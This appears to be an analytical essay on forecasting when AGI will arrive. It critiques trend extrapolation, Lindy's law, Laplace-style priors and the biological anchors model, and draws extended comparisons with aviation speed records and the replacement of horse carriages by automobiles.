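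The slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids can mean that gains from a particular technique will flatten, or that performance will flatten whatever technique people use. In aviation, gains from individual techniques flattened several times while the record kept rising, and the record flattened only when no new technique replaced the last one. AI would stall in the same way only if LLMs reached a limit and nothing replaced them in time.

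Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who predict that a trend will stop. He says they should either model what drives progress, with figures for things like data centres and better algorithms, or explain why they don't expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. He cites United Nations forecasters, who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and official forecasters of solar power, who made the same kind of mistake about its growth. These cases show that experts can repeatedly announce the end of a trend too early, but he chose them to make that point, so they cannot show how often trends continue.

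### Choosing the metric afterwards

Whether speed stopped improving in 1976 depends on which vehicles count. Alexander's chart covers aircraft. Hetman's chart put rockets on the same line, and people had been orbiting the Earth at about 28,000 km/h since 1961, so that line had gone far past 3,500 km/h before the aircraft record was set. For a passenger crossing the Atlantic, the relevant speed is that of the fastest airliner with seats on sale, and that speed fell when Concorde retired.

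Each of these metrics is sensible for some question, but a person looking back can choose whichever gave the straightest line and then present it as evidence that technology progresses smoothly. Kurzweil's chart is open to this suspicion because he chose the machines after they had become famous. An expensive computer that performed badly is less likely to be on anyone's list.

In hindsight, it can also be easy to miss a change in what people want. Before 1900 you could have compared carriages by speed, comfort or the cost of keeping a horse, but you might have learned little from a chart of any one of these about the features that later sold cars. An AI company might likewise find a technique that does poorly on today's tests but very well at something they don't measure.

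The remedy is to choose the metric before the results come in. The metric should also measure something people want for its own sake, so that a new technique cannot make it irrelevant. Forecasters have sometimes met the first condition, but the second is harder. Computing power, for example, is easy to measure, but people want it only for what it makes possible.

### What the trend costs

A trend can also stay smooth because people spend more and more to sustain it. Ayres gives an example from oil refining. William Burton's process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Refiners introduced better processes in 1922, 1936 and 1942, which cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop. Each performed 22% to 35% better than the one before. After 1942, performance on this measure stopped improving. A chart of performance up to that year would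 have shown steady improvement, even though the cost of developing a new process had risen about 160-fold.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about LLMs in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 and defines a model's accuracy, a, as 1 divided by its error in predicting text. The computing power needed to train the model, C, is then

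C = k·a^20

where k is a constant. To double the accuracy, a developer must multiply the computing power by 2^20, about a million. The same law that researchers celebrate for its regularity therefore describes very poor returns. Ord notes that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, three successive OpenAI models, took about 70 times as much computing power as the one before.

Better algorithms help, but on Ord's account they only reduce k and leave the exponent at 20. Ord cites estimates that developers were using four times as much computing power each year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computing power each year. Under the formula, accuracy then rises by about 13% a year (12 to the power 1/20 is 1.13), and the error halves in under six years. If companies stopped increasing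 computing power and only the algorithms improved, accuracy would rise by less than 6% a year and the error would take nearly 13 years to halve. So a forecaster who extends the trend in accuracy is also predicting that companies will keep building much larger data centres.

Ord leaves open the possibility that scaling will continue for some time. AI companies began with a lot of room to spend more, and a system that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous costs. Revenue from each generation of models may pay for the next, until companies run short of electricity, chips or data. The economic value of a model might also rise much faster than its accuracy at predicting text. AI differs in this way from aviation, where almost nobody wanted to pay for the next increase in speed.

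He also thinks a new technique could push progress above the trend. People learn to think without reading the whole internet, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. If someone found one and ran it in the data centres built for LLMs, he says, we might see a "step change" in what AI can do. Under the formula, a millionfold increase in computing power doubles accuracy when the exponent is 20, but would quadruple it if a new technique lowered the exponent to 10.

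Alexander's prediction that a successor would continue at the same rate looks doubtful, because the successor would need to give about the same return on computing power as LLMs did before they stalled, and he offers no reason to expect this. A technique with better returns would push performance above the old trend, perhaps suddenly, because the computing power would already exist. A technique that needed a different kind of hardware might leave performance below the trend for years.

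Ayres himself lost confidence in long-run exponentials. In *Turning point*, he argued that the forces behind economic growth were running out, including rising efficiency in turning fuel into useful work. He thought American growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon stop. The American economy has had two recessions since 2006 but is much larger now than it was then. Ayres had a detailed model of the causes, which Alexander asks of anyone who predicts a stop, but growth didn't stop when he feared it might.

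### Biological anchors

The fullest attempt to forecast AI in this way is a report of 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers would be able to train "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She extrapolated the computing power available for training, in four steps:

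1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she averaged several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One starts from the computing power of the human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution.
2. Project how much computing power developers will be able to afford, from their spending and the falling price of computation.
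3. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which developers can afford what they need.

Her central estimate fell in the 2050s. She allowed for new techniques in the third step. She divided this step into steady improvements to existing methods and the chance of a breakthrough that makes a practically impossible training task feasible.

For the steady part, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation each of six image-recognition programs, released between 2012 and 2019, needed to match the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can measure their results on a narrow test and work directly on improving them, whereas nobody had yet trained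 a transformative system to measure. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 that a new method changes how much computing power is needed, so an estimate based on the old methods is of little use. Alexander reports in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Yudkowsky expected a change too large to model as a rate of algorithmic progress. For example, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 with any amount of the available resources, but many people could by 1920. Yudkowsky also expected transformative AI earlier than Cotra did, because if deep learning would not produce it until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method before then.

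How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Suppose that developers in 2020 had a trillionth of the computing power they needed, and that their effective supply, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew 3.6-fold every year. They would then have enough in about 22 years. A new method that cut the requirement tenfold would shorten the wait by less than two years, and one that cut it a thousandfold would shorten it by between five and six. A forecast of this kind can therefore stay roughly right despite quite large surprises, but it would fail if a new method were so different that the brain's computing power was no guide to how much the method needs.

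Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to a more ordinary cause, an underestimate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Alexander explains that their estimate was based on progress in matching an image program from 2012, an easy target on which researchers had already made the simplest gains. Algorithms for the most advanced AI had been improving much faster.

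In the simplified calculation, growth of 10.7-fold a year closes the trillionfold gap in about 12 years, ten years sooner than before. A mistake about the growth rate compounds every year, so it moves the date far more than a tenfold mistake about the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had warned in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like the growth rate. The model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as most forecasters now expect.

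Crox found that Davidson's model with the corrected figures gives a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander counts this as a success for the approach because it agrees with what many people in the field now expect. But by his reckoning AGI has not arrived, so the date can only be compared with other forecasts so far. Those forecasters have seen the same trends, so their agreement is weak evidence. A commenter on the review at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped the original answer, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithms had led to an embarrassingly early date. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, which left her little freedom on that figure. The commenter pointed out that her later revision shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so she did have freedom elsewhere.

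Alexander also counts the years since 2020 as a success for Cotra's bet that progress would be smooth and measurable. He sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and he regards the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length as a smaller change. If he is right, Cotra's forecast has not yet been tested against a change of technique, which is the test that matters for the carriage analogy. Developers spent those years improving LLMs, so the smooth trend shows that computing power was a good guide to progress while the basic technique stayed the same. It is little evidence about whether the trend would continue if a new technique replaced LLMs.

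## The case for estimating arrival from how often new techniques have appeared

The dates of past great earthquakes in Chile are enough to give a rough probability of another, even though nobody can say when it will hit. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) used only the dates of the three latest Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above (2010, 2014 and 2015) to calculate a 62% chance of another before 2030.

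Some forecasters concede that no chart of LLM performance shows when a new AI technique will be discovered, so they estimate the chance from how often people have made discoveries of that kind. Scott Alexander bases his estimate only on the year of the last such discovery.

### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifetime should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. Here the lifetime is the wait between one new technique and the next. Suppose these waits follow a Pareto distribution in which half of the waits that reach 10 years also reach 20, and half of those reach 40. The chance that a wait exceeds x years is then c/x, where c is the shortest possible wait.

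If t years have already passed, the chance that the wait goes on for at least a more years is

(c/(t + a)) ÷ (c/t) = t/(t + a)

and so the chance that the next technique comes within those a years is

a/(t + a)

The shortest wait, c, cancels out, so the forecaster doesn't need to know it. The chance reaches 50% when a equals t, and 25% when a is a third of t.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait for a new technique from the time since two earlier ones. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For something as revolutionary as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs one more such advance should still allow a 25% chance that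 the advance comes in the next three to five years, which is about as long as believers in LLMs expect to wait for AGI.

The three-year figure is less than half the median because the estimated chance of a new technique appearing in a given year is highest at the start. That chance is 1 in 10 for the coming year. If nothing has appeared by 2035, it will fall to 1 in 19 for the following year, because a longer wait is evidence that such techniques are rare. There is also a 10% chance that the wait will last more than another 81 years.

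"About as long again" can refer to the median or the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the distribution for the mean. If the mean remaining wait always equals the time already passed, the chance that a wait exceeds x years falls as 1/x², whereas it falls as 1/x if the median does. Nine years after the transformer, the median remaining wait would be under four years instead of nine, with a 25% chance that the wait ends within 17 months. Alexander's figures follow the median version, in which the mean wait is infinite.

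### What to count

Lindy's law also follows from a different starting point, which can use more than one date. Suppose new techniques appear at random, at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that none appears in the next a years is e^(−λa). The forecaster doesn't know λ and needs an initial belief about it. Sevilla and Erdil choose the only belief that stays the same whether we measure time in months or years, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. A rate between one per thousand years and one per century is then as likely as a rate between one per century and one per decade.

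If k techniques have appeared in T years, Bayes' rule turns this into a belief proportional to λ^(k−1)·e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λa) over that belief gives (T/(T + a))^k for the chance that nothing appears, so the chance of at least one new technique within a years is

1 − (T/(T + a))^k

With k equal to 1, this is Lindy's law. The table applies the formula to Alexander's list of landmarks, with 2026 as the present.

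| Techniques counted | Years on record | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 36% | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16% | 24% | 16 years |
| Deep learning, transformer | 16 | 29% | 42% | 7 years |
| Deep learning, transformer, reasoning at length | 16 | 40% | 56% | 4 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, deep learning, transformer | 59 | 14% | 22% | 15 years |

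Most of these rows are reasonable answers to nearly the same question. If we want to date the next technique at least as revolutionary as the transformer, we should count deep learning too, because Alexander regards it as the bigger change. Including it cuts the median from nine years to seven. But extending the count back to 1967 raises the median to 15, because his list has nothing between 1967 and 2010. Adding the 2024 models that reason at length makes new techniques look frequent only because it counts a smaller advance, and an advance of that size is less likely to be what AGI needs.

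The list also covers only the ancestors of LLMs, so it leaves out techniques such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by people. If the next technique may come from outside the LLM lineage, as Thane Ruthenis expects, a record of how often new techniques appear should include the ones that fell out of use.

Sevilla and Erdil also point out that a period chosen to start with a discovery is certain to contain one, so that discovery is no evidence about the rate and shouldn't count. Without it, Alexander's nine years contain no discoveries, and the formula gives a zero chance of any in future. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary discovery, which restores Lindy's law. They warn that this makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule performs worst when there is prior reason to expect a long wait and the record is short, as it is with Alexander's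 nine years.

### Geysers and dogs

Alexander defends the law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a story about two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. A passer-by who knows nothing else should doubt that the first will erupt within the hour, because they are unlikely to have arrived at the very end of such a long cycle. The second may well erupt in that time.

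The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule with the same formula in *Nature* in 1993. He argued that someone who observes a thing at no special moment is equally likely to see it at any point in its life, and so has an even chance of seeing it in the first half. He applied this to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a 12-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know a thing's age, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such things last, after ruling out lifetimes shorter than that age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice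 its age. Gott declined, saying his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs were dead, and Caves would have won every bet.

Caves accepts that the rule is correct if the forecaster's belief about total lifetimes has no time scale built into it. That belief is the Pareto distribution from which Lindy's law followed above. He thinks the rule is the best available when we can't identify any relevant time scale, but that for most human institutions we can. The rule's error can go in either direction. The Chicago White Sox had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, so in 1996 Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every club had the same chance each year gives 26%, and they won in 2005.

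New techniques in AI are more like the geyser than the dog, because nobody has a table of their normal lifespans. The gaps in Alexander's list run from two years to 43. Still, we do know something about them, and a little knowledge matters when the record is short. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI. He offers the assumption as a default for people who have no model of AI progress, which is a weaker claim than Gott's and easier to defend.

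### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 2021, Tom Davidson tried to build time scales into a forecaster's initial belief. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he asks what someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, should believe about when AGI will arrive. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate covers AGI built with any technique.

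Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days, and answered (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that fails if it doesn't produce AGI. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036 is 20%.

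Davidson thinks that this is far too high. The same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. It also depends on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%. His generalised rule makes the chance of success in the next trial

1/(N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance that the first trial succeeds, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson usually keeps v at 1. The chance of success within a years, after t years of failure, is then

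a/(t + a + N − 1)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 years added to the time researchers have already spent without success. A forecaster who sets N at 300 reasons as if researchers had already failed for 299 years when the work began. The added years are the time scale that Caves found missing.

To choose N, Davidson looked for similar cases. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to develop and did develop, and their median completion time was 75 years. Noted mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He also argued that developments which transform work and society are too rare for the first-year chance of AGI to exceed about 1 in 130. He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. A chance of 1 in 300 in the first year gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

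The start date matters less than it does for Alexander. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% only to 4.8%. The calculation already counts 299 years before the start date, so another 44 make little difference. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the result to 0.2%. Davidson replies that technology progressed much less in an ancient year than in a modern one. With years weighted accordingly, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 modern years and the result rises to 3%.

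How he defines a trial has a larger effect. He also tried defining it as a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system. Both had been growing quickly, so many more trials would fit in before 2036. His central estimates are 4% using calendar time, 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. The 15% is partly due to his giving half the weight to a late start date. Weighting all three, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

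By design, the method does not take into account what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses, and it has since become a serious one. When time is measured in calendar years, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the following 16 years by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the calculation leaves out the enormous improvement in AI systems over those six years. His 8% is therefore a starting point, as he intended, and a forecaster should add other evidence to it.

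Davidson's formula does help in judging very low estimates. Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. To get that from the formula, a forecaster would have to believe that AI research had less than a 1 in 6,900 chance of success in its first year. Davidson finds anything below 1 in 3,000 hard to justify. So Bouchard's figure has to be based almost entirely on evidence about the weaknesses of present systems, not on researchers' lack of success so far.

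Davidson's correction also shows how much Alexander's 25% depends on the starting estimate. Suppose that in 2017 someone had given a successor to the transformer a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in any one year. After nine years without one, the chance of one appearing within the next three is 10%.

### More researchers and harder ideas

All these formulas treat the underlying chance as constant from one trial to the next. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that technology improves, so AGI should become more likely each year. Others expect the chance to fall, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

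Alexander answers that the two effects roughly cancel. Fields gain researchers as their problems get harder, and in practice the time between advances stays about the same. He adds that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace and that AI systems will soon do research too, so he expects the next technique sooner than Lindy's law implies.

Davidson has a model in which this cancellation occurs. He borrows it from the economist Charles Jones:

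rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. Jones inferred from this that φ is below 1. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. This implies that the chance is also the same for each 1% increase in cumulative research. If the number of researchers in a field grows at a steady exponential rate, the field completes the same number of these 1% increases every year, so the chance per year is constant.

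The cancellation therefore depends on the workforce continuing to grow. At 11% a year, Davidson's estimate for AI, cumulative research doubles in a little over six years. If the workforce stopped growing, the next doubling would take about nine years and the one after that about 18.

Faster growth raises Davidson's estimate less than one might expect, because a fast-growing field will make more attempts in future but has also made more failed attempts already. American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year. Replacing that figure with 11% raised the estimate from 4% to 8%, and replacing it with 21% would raise the estimate only to 11%.

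Alexander's appeal to the growing number of researchers fits badly with his claim that AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he is right, much of that growth has been in LLM research, and discovering a successor depends on the much smaller number of people looking for one.

Davidson also tested whether his results would change if success required completing a series of steps in order. In that model the chance of success is very low at first, because nobody can finish the last step before the others. It later rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, this model and the simple one agreed to within a factor of two. By then all but one of the steps might have been completed, and the forecaster doesn't know how many remain.

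### Whether the next technique would be enough

Alexander's 25% is the chance of a technique as revolutionary as the transformer. This equals the chance of the technique that leads to AGI only if the next such technique is enough to get there, which he grants his opponents for the sake of argument. But people who think LLMs won't become AGI also think neither deep learning nor the transformer was enough.

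Suppose each new technique has a chance s of being enough. Techniques that are enough then arrive at s times the overall rate, and the chance that one arrives within a years becomes sa/(t + sa). If t is nine years and s is one half, the chance is 14% within three years and 22% within five, and the median wait is 18 years.

Laplace's rule can give a value for s, the chance that the next technique is enough for AGI. If the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer all fell short, s is 1 in 5. The chance that AGI's missing technique arrives within three years is then 6%, and within five years 10%. The median wait is 45 years.

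If AGI instead needs exactly two more techniques of this size, the chance that both arrive within a years is (a/(t + a))², which is 6% for three years and 13% for five. The median is 22 years. Ruthenis, who thinks a few major insights are missing, would probably prefer this assumption.

These estimates are well below Alexander's, though still far above 0.1%. Laplace's rule may also be too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for what researchers have learned from earlier failures. In 1967 nobody could test a system that wrote fluent prose and see what it still couldn't do. Someone with good evidence that today's systems lack one particular ability, such as learning from a few examples, could reasonably put s much higher than 1 in 5.

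### From discovery to a working system

The estimate so far gives the date of a technique's discovery. The first paper on a technique doesn't change much by itself, and five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. If the next technique took as long, anything discovered from now on would have its first great success in 2031 at the earliest. Alexander's 25% chance would then apply to eight years from now instead of three, and his comparison with the dates that believers in LLMs expect would no longer hold.

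Alexander expects a much shorter lag now that the data centres exist. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, he says, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

This is a good reason to expect a shorter lag before the first commercial success, but a weaker reason to expect a shorter lag before AGI. ChatGPT was not AGI, and according to Alexander, LLMs still aren't, nine years after the transformer. In that time, developers also needed ideas that computing power alone would not have supplied, including training on human feedback and reasoning at length. Developers could reuse some of these ideas for the next technique, but it might also need new ones.

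The lag also makes it unclear when to start counting, because people recognise a technique late. In 2018, a forecaster who saw deep learning as the latest great advance would have counted eight years since 2010 and given an even chance of a successor by 2026. But researchers had already published the transformer in 2017. The next technique may also have been published already, as Steven Byrnes argued against Bouchard. If so, part of the lag has already passed.

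We can also date each technique by its first great success and forecast the next success directly, without adding a lag. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, so Lindy's law gives a median of four more years, compared with 14 for a nine-year wait followed by a five-year lag. A single success four years ago is very weak evidence. If we add deep learning's first great success in image recognition, which Bouchard dates to 2011, there are two successes in 15 years and the median becomes about six more years. The forecast is for another advance on the scale of ChatGPT, and such an advance could fall well short of AGI.

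## What happened when automobiles replaced horse carriages

Frank Geels's 2005 paper, *The Dynamics of Transitions in Socio-technical Systems*, examines the American shift from horse carriages to automobiles between 1860 and 1930. Geels found that the electric tram and the bicycle both spread before the car and prepared the way for it. The carriage analogy leaves them out because it treats the change as a simple substitution of cars for horses.

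### Trams, bicycles and engines

Horses did most of the local transport in American cities of the 1870s. When influenza struck the horses in 1872, firemen had to pull their own wagons and families postponed weddings and funerals, according to The Scientist's *Horse sense*. Horses were also expensive to feed and stable, and they left the streets filthy.

Electric trams were the first machines to take over much of this work. Street railway companies began replacing their horses in the late 1880s, and by 1900 the country had 14,000 miles of electric railway, according to *How the Auto, Truck & Airplane Replaced the Train, Horse, and Bicycle*. Residents had used streets for trading, talking and playing as well as for travel, and Geels thinks trams got them used to fast machines running through the middle.

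Unlike tram passengers, cyclists could leave at any hour and go almost anywhere. The cycling craze of the 1890s gave many Americans a taste for touring the countryside, and cyclists campaigned for better roads. Bicycle workshops also learned to make parts that cars would need, including ball bearings, chain drives and air-filled tyres. The car that Carl Benz completed in Germany in 1885 looked more like a large tricycle than a carriage. It had a frame of steel tubes and three wire-spoked wheels, according to Mercedes-Benz's *The original "Benz Patent Motor Car", 1886*.

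The automobile's engine was first used in factories. James Watt's steam engines were enormous for the power they produced, and according to *The Triumph of the Automobile and Its Incipient Decline*, steam needed almost a century of development before anyone could use it successfully for transport. In the 1870s Nikolaus Otto began selling an engine that burned its fuel inside the cylinder and so needed no boiler, and workshops bought such engines to drive machinery. Benz built a stationary petrol engine, which first ran on New Year's Eve 1879, and it sold well enough to give him time to work on a car.

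Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach developed a small, light engine, and by the end of 1885 they had put it in a motorcycle and a motorboat. In March 1886 Daimler adapted a stagecoach to hold it. *Gottlieb Daimler's First Automobile (March 8, 1886)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the top speed as 18 km/h. Mercedes-Benz emphasises that Benz, who had not started from a carriage, designed the engine, chassis and drivetrain together as one machine.

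Thane Ruthenis is right that the car did not develop from the horse, but it did develop partly from the carriage. Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, calls most American cars up to the late 1920s "literally horseless carriages" and reports that almost all of them had wooden bodies. Coachbuilders in 1880 were improving what would become the body of the automobile, while engine makers in another industry were improving the engine.

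### Steam, electricity and petrol

Even after inventors had built working cars, it was unclear which kind people would buy. According to census figures, American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which 40% ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol.

Each kind had serious faults. A steam car was powerful and needed no gear changes, but the driver had to wait for steam and keep finding water. An electric car was quiet and started at once, but couldn't go far from a charging point. A petrol car was noisy and smelly, and its driver had to start it by turning a crank, which could break an arm. But the car could travel a long way, and the driver could refuel it from a can.

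According to Geels, the first buyers of petrol cars wanted to race or tour, and cared more about speed and range than comfort. Manufacturers then made the cars more practical. Ford's Model T, on sale from 1908, was cheap and sat high enough off the ground for country roads, and electric starters began to replace the crank in 1912. Steam and electric cars had largely disappeared by the 1930s, when, as Nakicenovic notes, most manufacturers adopted similar designs.

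Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that motor vehicles would replace horses, but if they had used that year's production figures to predict which kind, they would have chosen steam or electric vehicles instead of gasoline ones.

### How quickly cars improved and spread

Benz's first car had about the power of one working horse. Mercedes-Benz puts it at 0.75 horsepower and Google Arts & Culture at 0.88. The two figures probably come from different tests. According to *1886 Benz Patent Motor Car*, Benz measured two-thirds of a horsepower at 250 revolutions a minute, and a technical university later measured 0.9 at 400. One horsepower is Watt's estimate of how fast a horse could work in a mill. The Chronicle of the Horse gives this as pushing 33,000 pounds one foot in a minute. The car, which weighed 265 kg and could do 12 km/h (roughly the speed of a trotting horse), attracted little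 public interest.

The first car named Mercedes, which Daimler's company completed in November 1900, had 35 horsepower, weighed 1,000 kg and could do almost 90 km/h, according to Mercedes-Benz. eMercedesBenz's *Mercedes-Benz History* says that only the version with a light sports body came close to 90 km/h, and that the ordinary one could do 75. Power per tonne had risen from about 3 horsepower to 35 in 15 years. The Mercedes was a racing car for rich customers, but the Model T of 1908 had nearly the same power for its weight and could do about 70 km/h.

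Horses hardly changed over the same period. Race times had fallen by a little more than 5% by 1910, when all jockeys had adopted the modern crouch. Physics Today's *The racehorse's debt to its jockey* (2009) reports evidence that the way a crouching jockey moves explains much of the improvement.

Nakicenovic gives the numbers for the United States. Americans had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, 8,000 in 1900, almost half a million in 1910, and more than ten million in 1922. In 1930 they had 23 million cars alone. In 1905 there were about 3.3 million horses and mules outside farming and another 22 million draft animals on farms. By 1930 the number outside farming had fallen to 0.3 million.

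To describe the changeover, he uses a formula that Fisher and Pry had developed for one technology replacing another:

f / (1 − f) = e^(αt + β)

where f is the new technology's share of the total at time t, and α and β are constants. The left side is the ratio of new to old, here cars to horses, and the formula makes it grow by the same percentage every year. The share then follows an S-curve whose ceiling is known in advance, because no share can exceed 100%.

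Cars made up 1% of road vehicles shortly after 1900, 50% in 1917 and nearly all of them in 1930. Their share of vehicles produced reached 50% in 1914 and almost 100% by 1924. If cars made up 1% of road vehicles in 1902, the ratio of cars to horses grew by about 36% a year until 1917.

Nakicenovic fitted these curves long after automobiles had replaced horses, and his data were poor. He had only occasional estimates of the number of horses and had to assume one vehicle per horse, although many wagons needed two or more horses.

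He also claims that the total number of road vehicles, counting horses as vehicles, grew by about 4.2% a year from 1850 onwards, with no pronounced change when cars replaced horses. That would make it a trend that continued through a change of technique, but by his own counts the total grew by 8% a year between 1905 and 1930, from about 3.4 million to 23.3 million. At 4.2% a year, it would have reached only 9.5 million. A gap of that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than a century and rises several hundredfold. Cars outnumbered the horses they replaced because many people who had never kept a horse bought a car.

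### Whether early cars were much better than horses

In his exchange with Ruthenis, Thomas Kwa said that cars of around 1910 were only a little better than horses, and that cars probably less than doubled the rate at which long-distance travel in the United States was getting faster. He wanted to show that performance can improve steadily even when a new technique doesn't descend from the old one. He estimated that the rate of AI progress would need to rise about eightfold for Ruthenis's scenario, in which one discovery in the 2030s changes the world within a year.

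The first claim depends on what "better" means. A Model T was four or five times as fast as a trotting horse, but only about 10% of American roads had a hard surface in 1910, so drivers could seldom go that fast for long. Cars also cost far more than carriages. The Model T sold for $850 at first. Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job* says the carriage industry made over a million vehicles worth $32 million in 1890, or about $30 each. A carriage owner also had to buy and feed a horse, but the difference was still large.

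Purchases are probably the best evidence of how people weighed speed against cost. In 1914 Americans bought about as many new buggies as new cars, which they would not have done if the car had been much better value for most of them. Kwa's claim is therefore reasonable about value for money but wrong about speed. Forecasts of AI usually concern what the best system can do, even if it is expensive. The comparable measure for cars is the speed of the best car, which was already far higher than a horse's by 1901.

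His second claim is probably correct, because Americans already had almost 200,000 miles of railway in 1900. Horatio Nelson Jackson took 63 days to make the first crossing of the country by car in 1903, when a train passenger could have done it in less than a week. Nakicenovic thinks cars became serious competitors of trains on long journeys only after they had replaced horses on short ones.

But long-distance speed is a poor test of Kwa's idea, because cars could hardly affect a trend that depended on trains. Speed on ordinary roads is the better test, since cars did replace the previous best method there. Coaches in 1880 were not much faster than good coaches had been fifty years earlier. Then, between 1886 and 1901, the top speed of cars rose from a trotting horse's pace to at least 75 km/h. The rate of improvement far more than doubled, since the old rate was close to zero.

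Even so, buyers mostly waited until cars were better than horses, as they usually do with a new technique. Benz's 1886 car was no faster than a horse and attracted few buyers, and his company built only about 1,200 of its first production model, introduced in 1894. Cars overtook horses without a sudden jump and kept improving at their own rate, which was much faster than that of horses.

### Steady engines and vanishing horses

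Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a different lesson from this history in his December 2025 essay "Horses", which looks at the engine instead of the carriage. He wrote that steam engines date from about 1700 and that engines then improved by about 20% every decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years, this had no visible effect on horses. But between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones expects AI to follow the same pattern, improving steadily for a long time and then suddenly replacing people.

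An improvement of 20% a decade compounds to a factor of 38 over 200 years. That may be about right for the work that engines got out of their fuel, but power relative to weight in early cars rose more than tenfold in 15 years. At 20% a decade, it would have risen by less than a third. Someone who followed only the slow trend would have missed the improvement that mattered for road transport.

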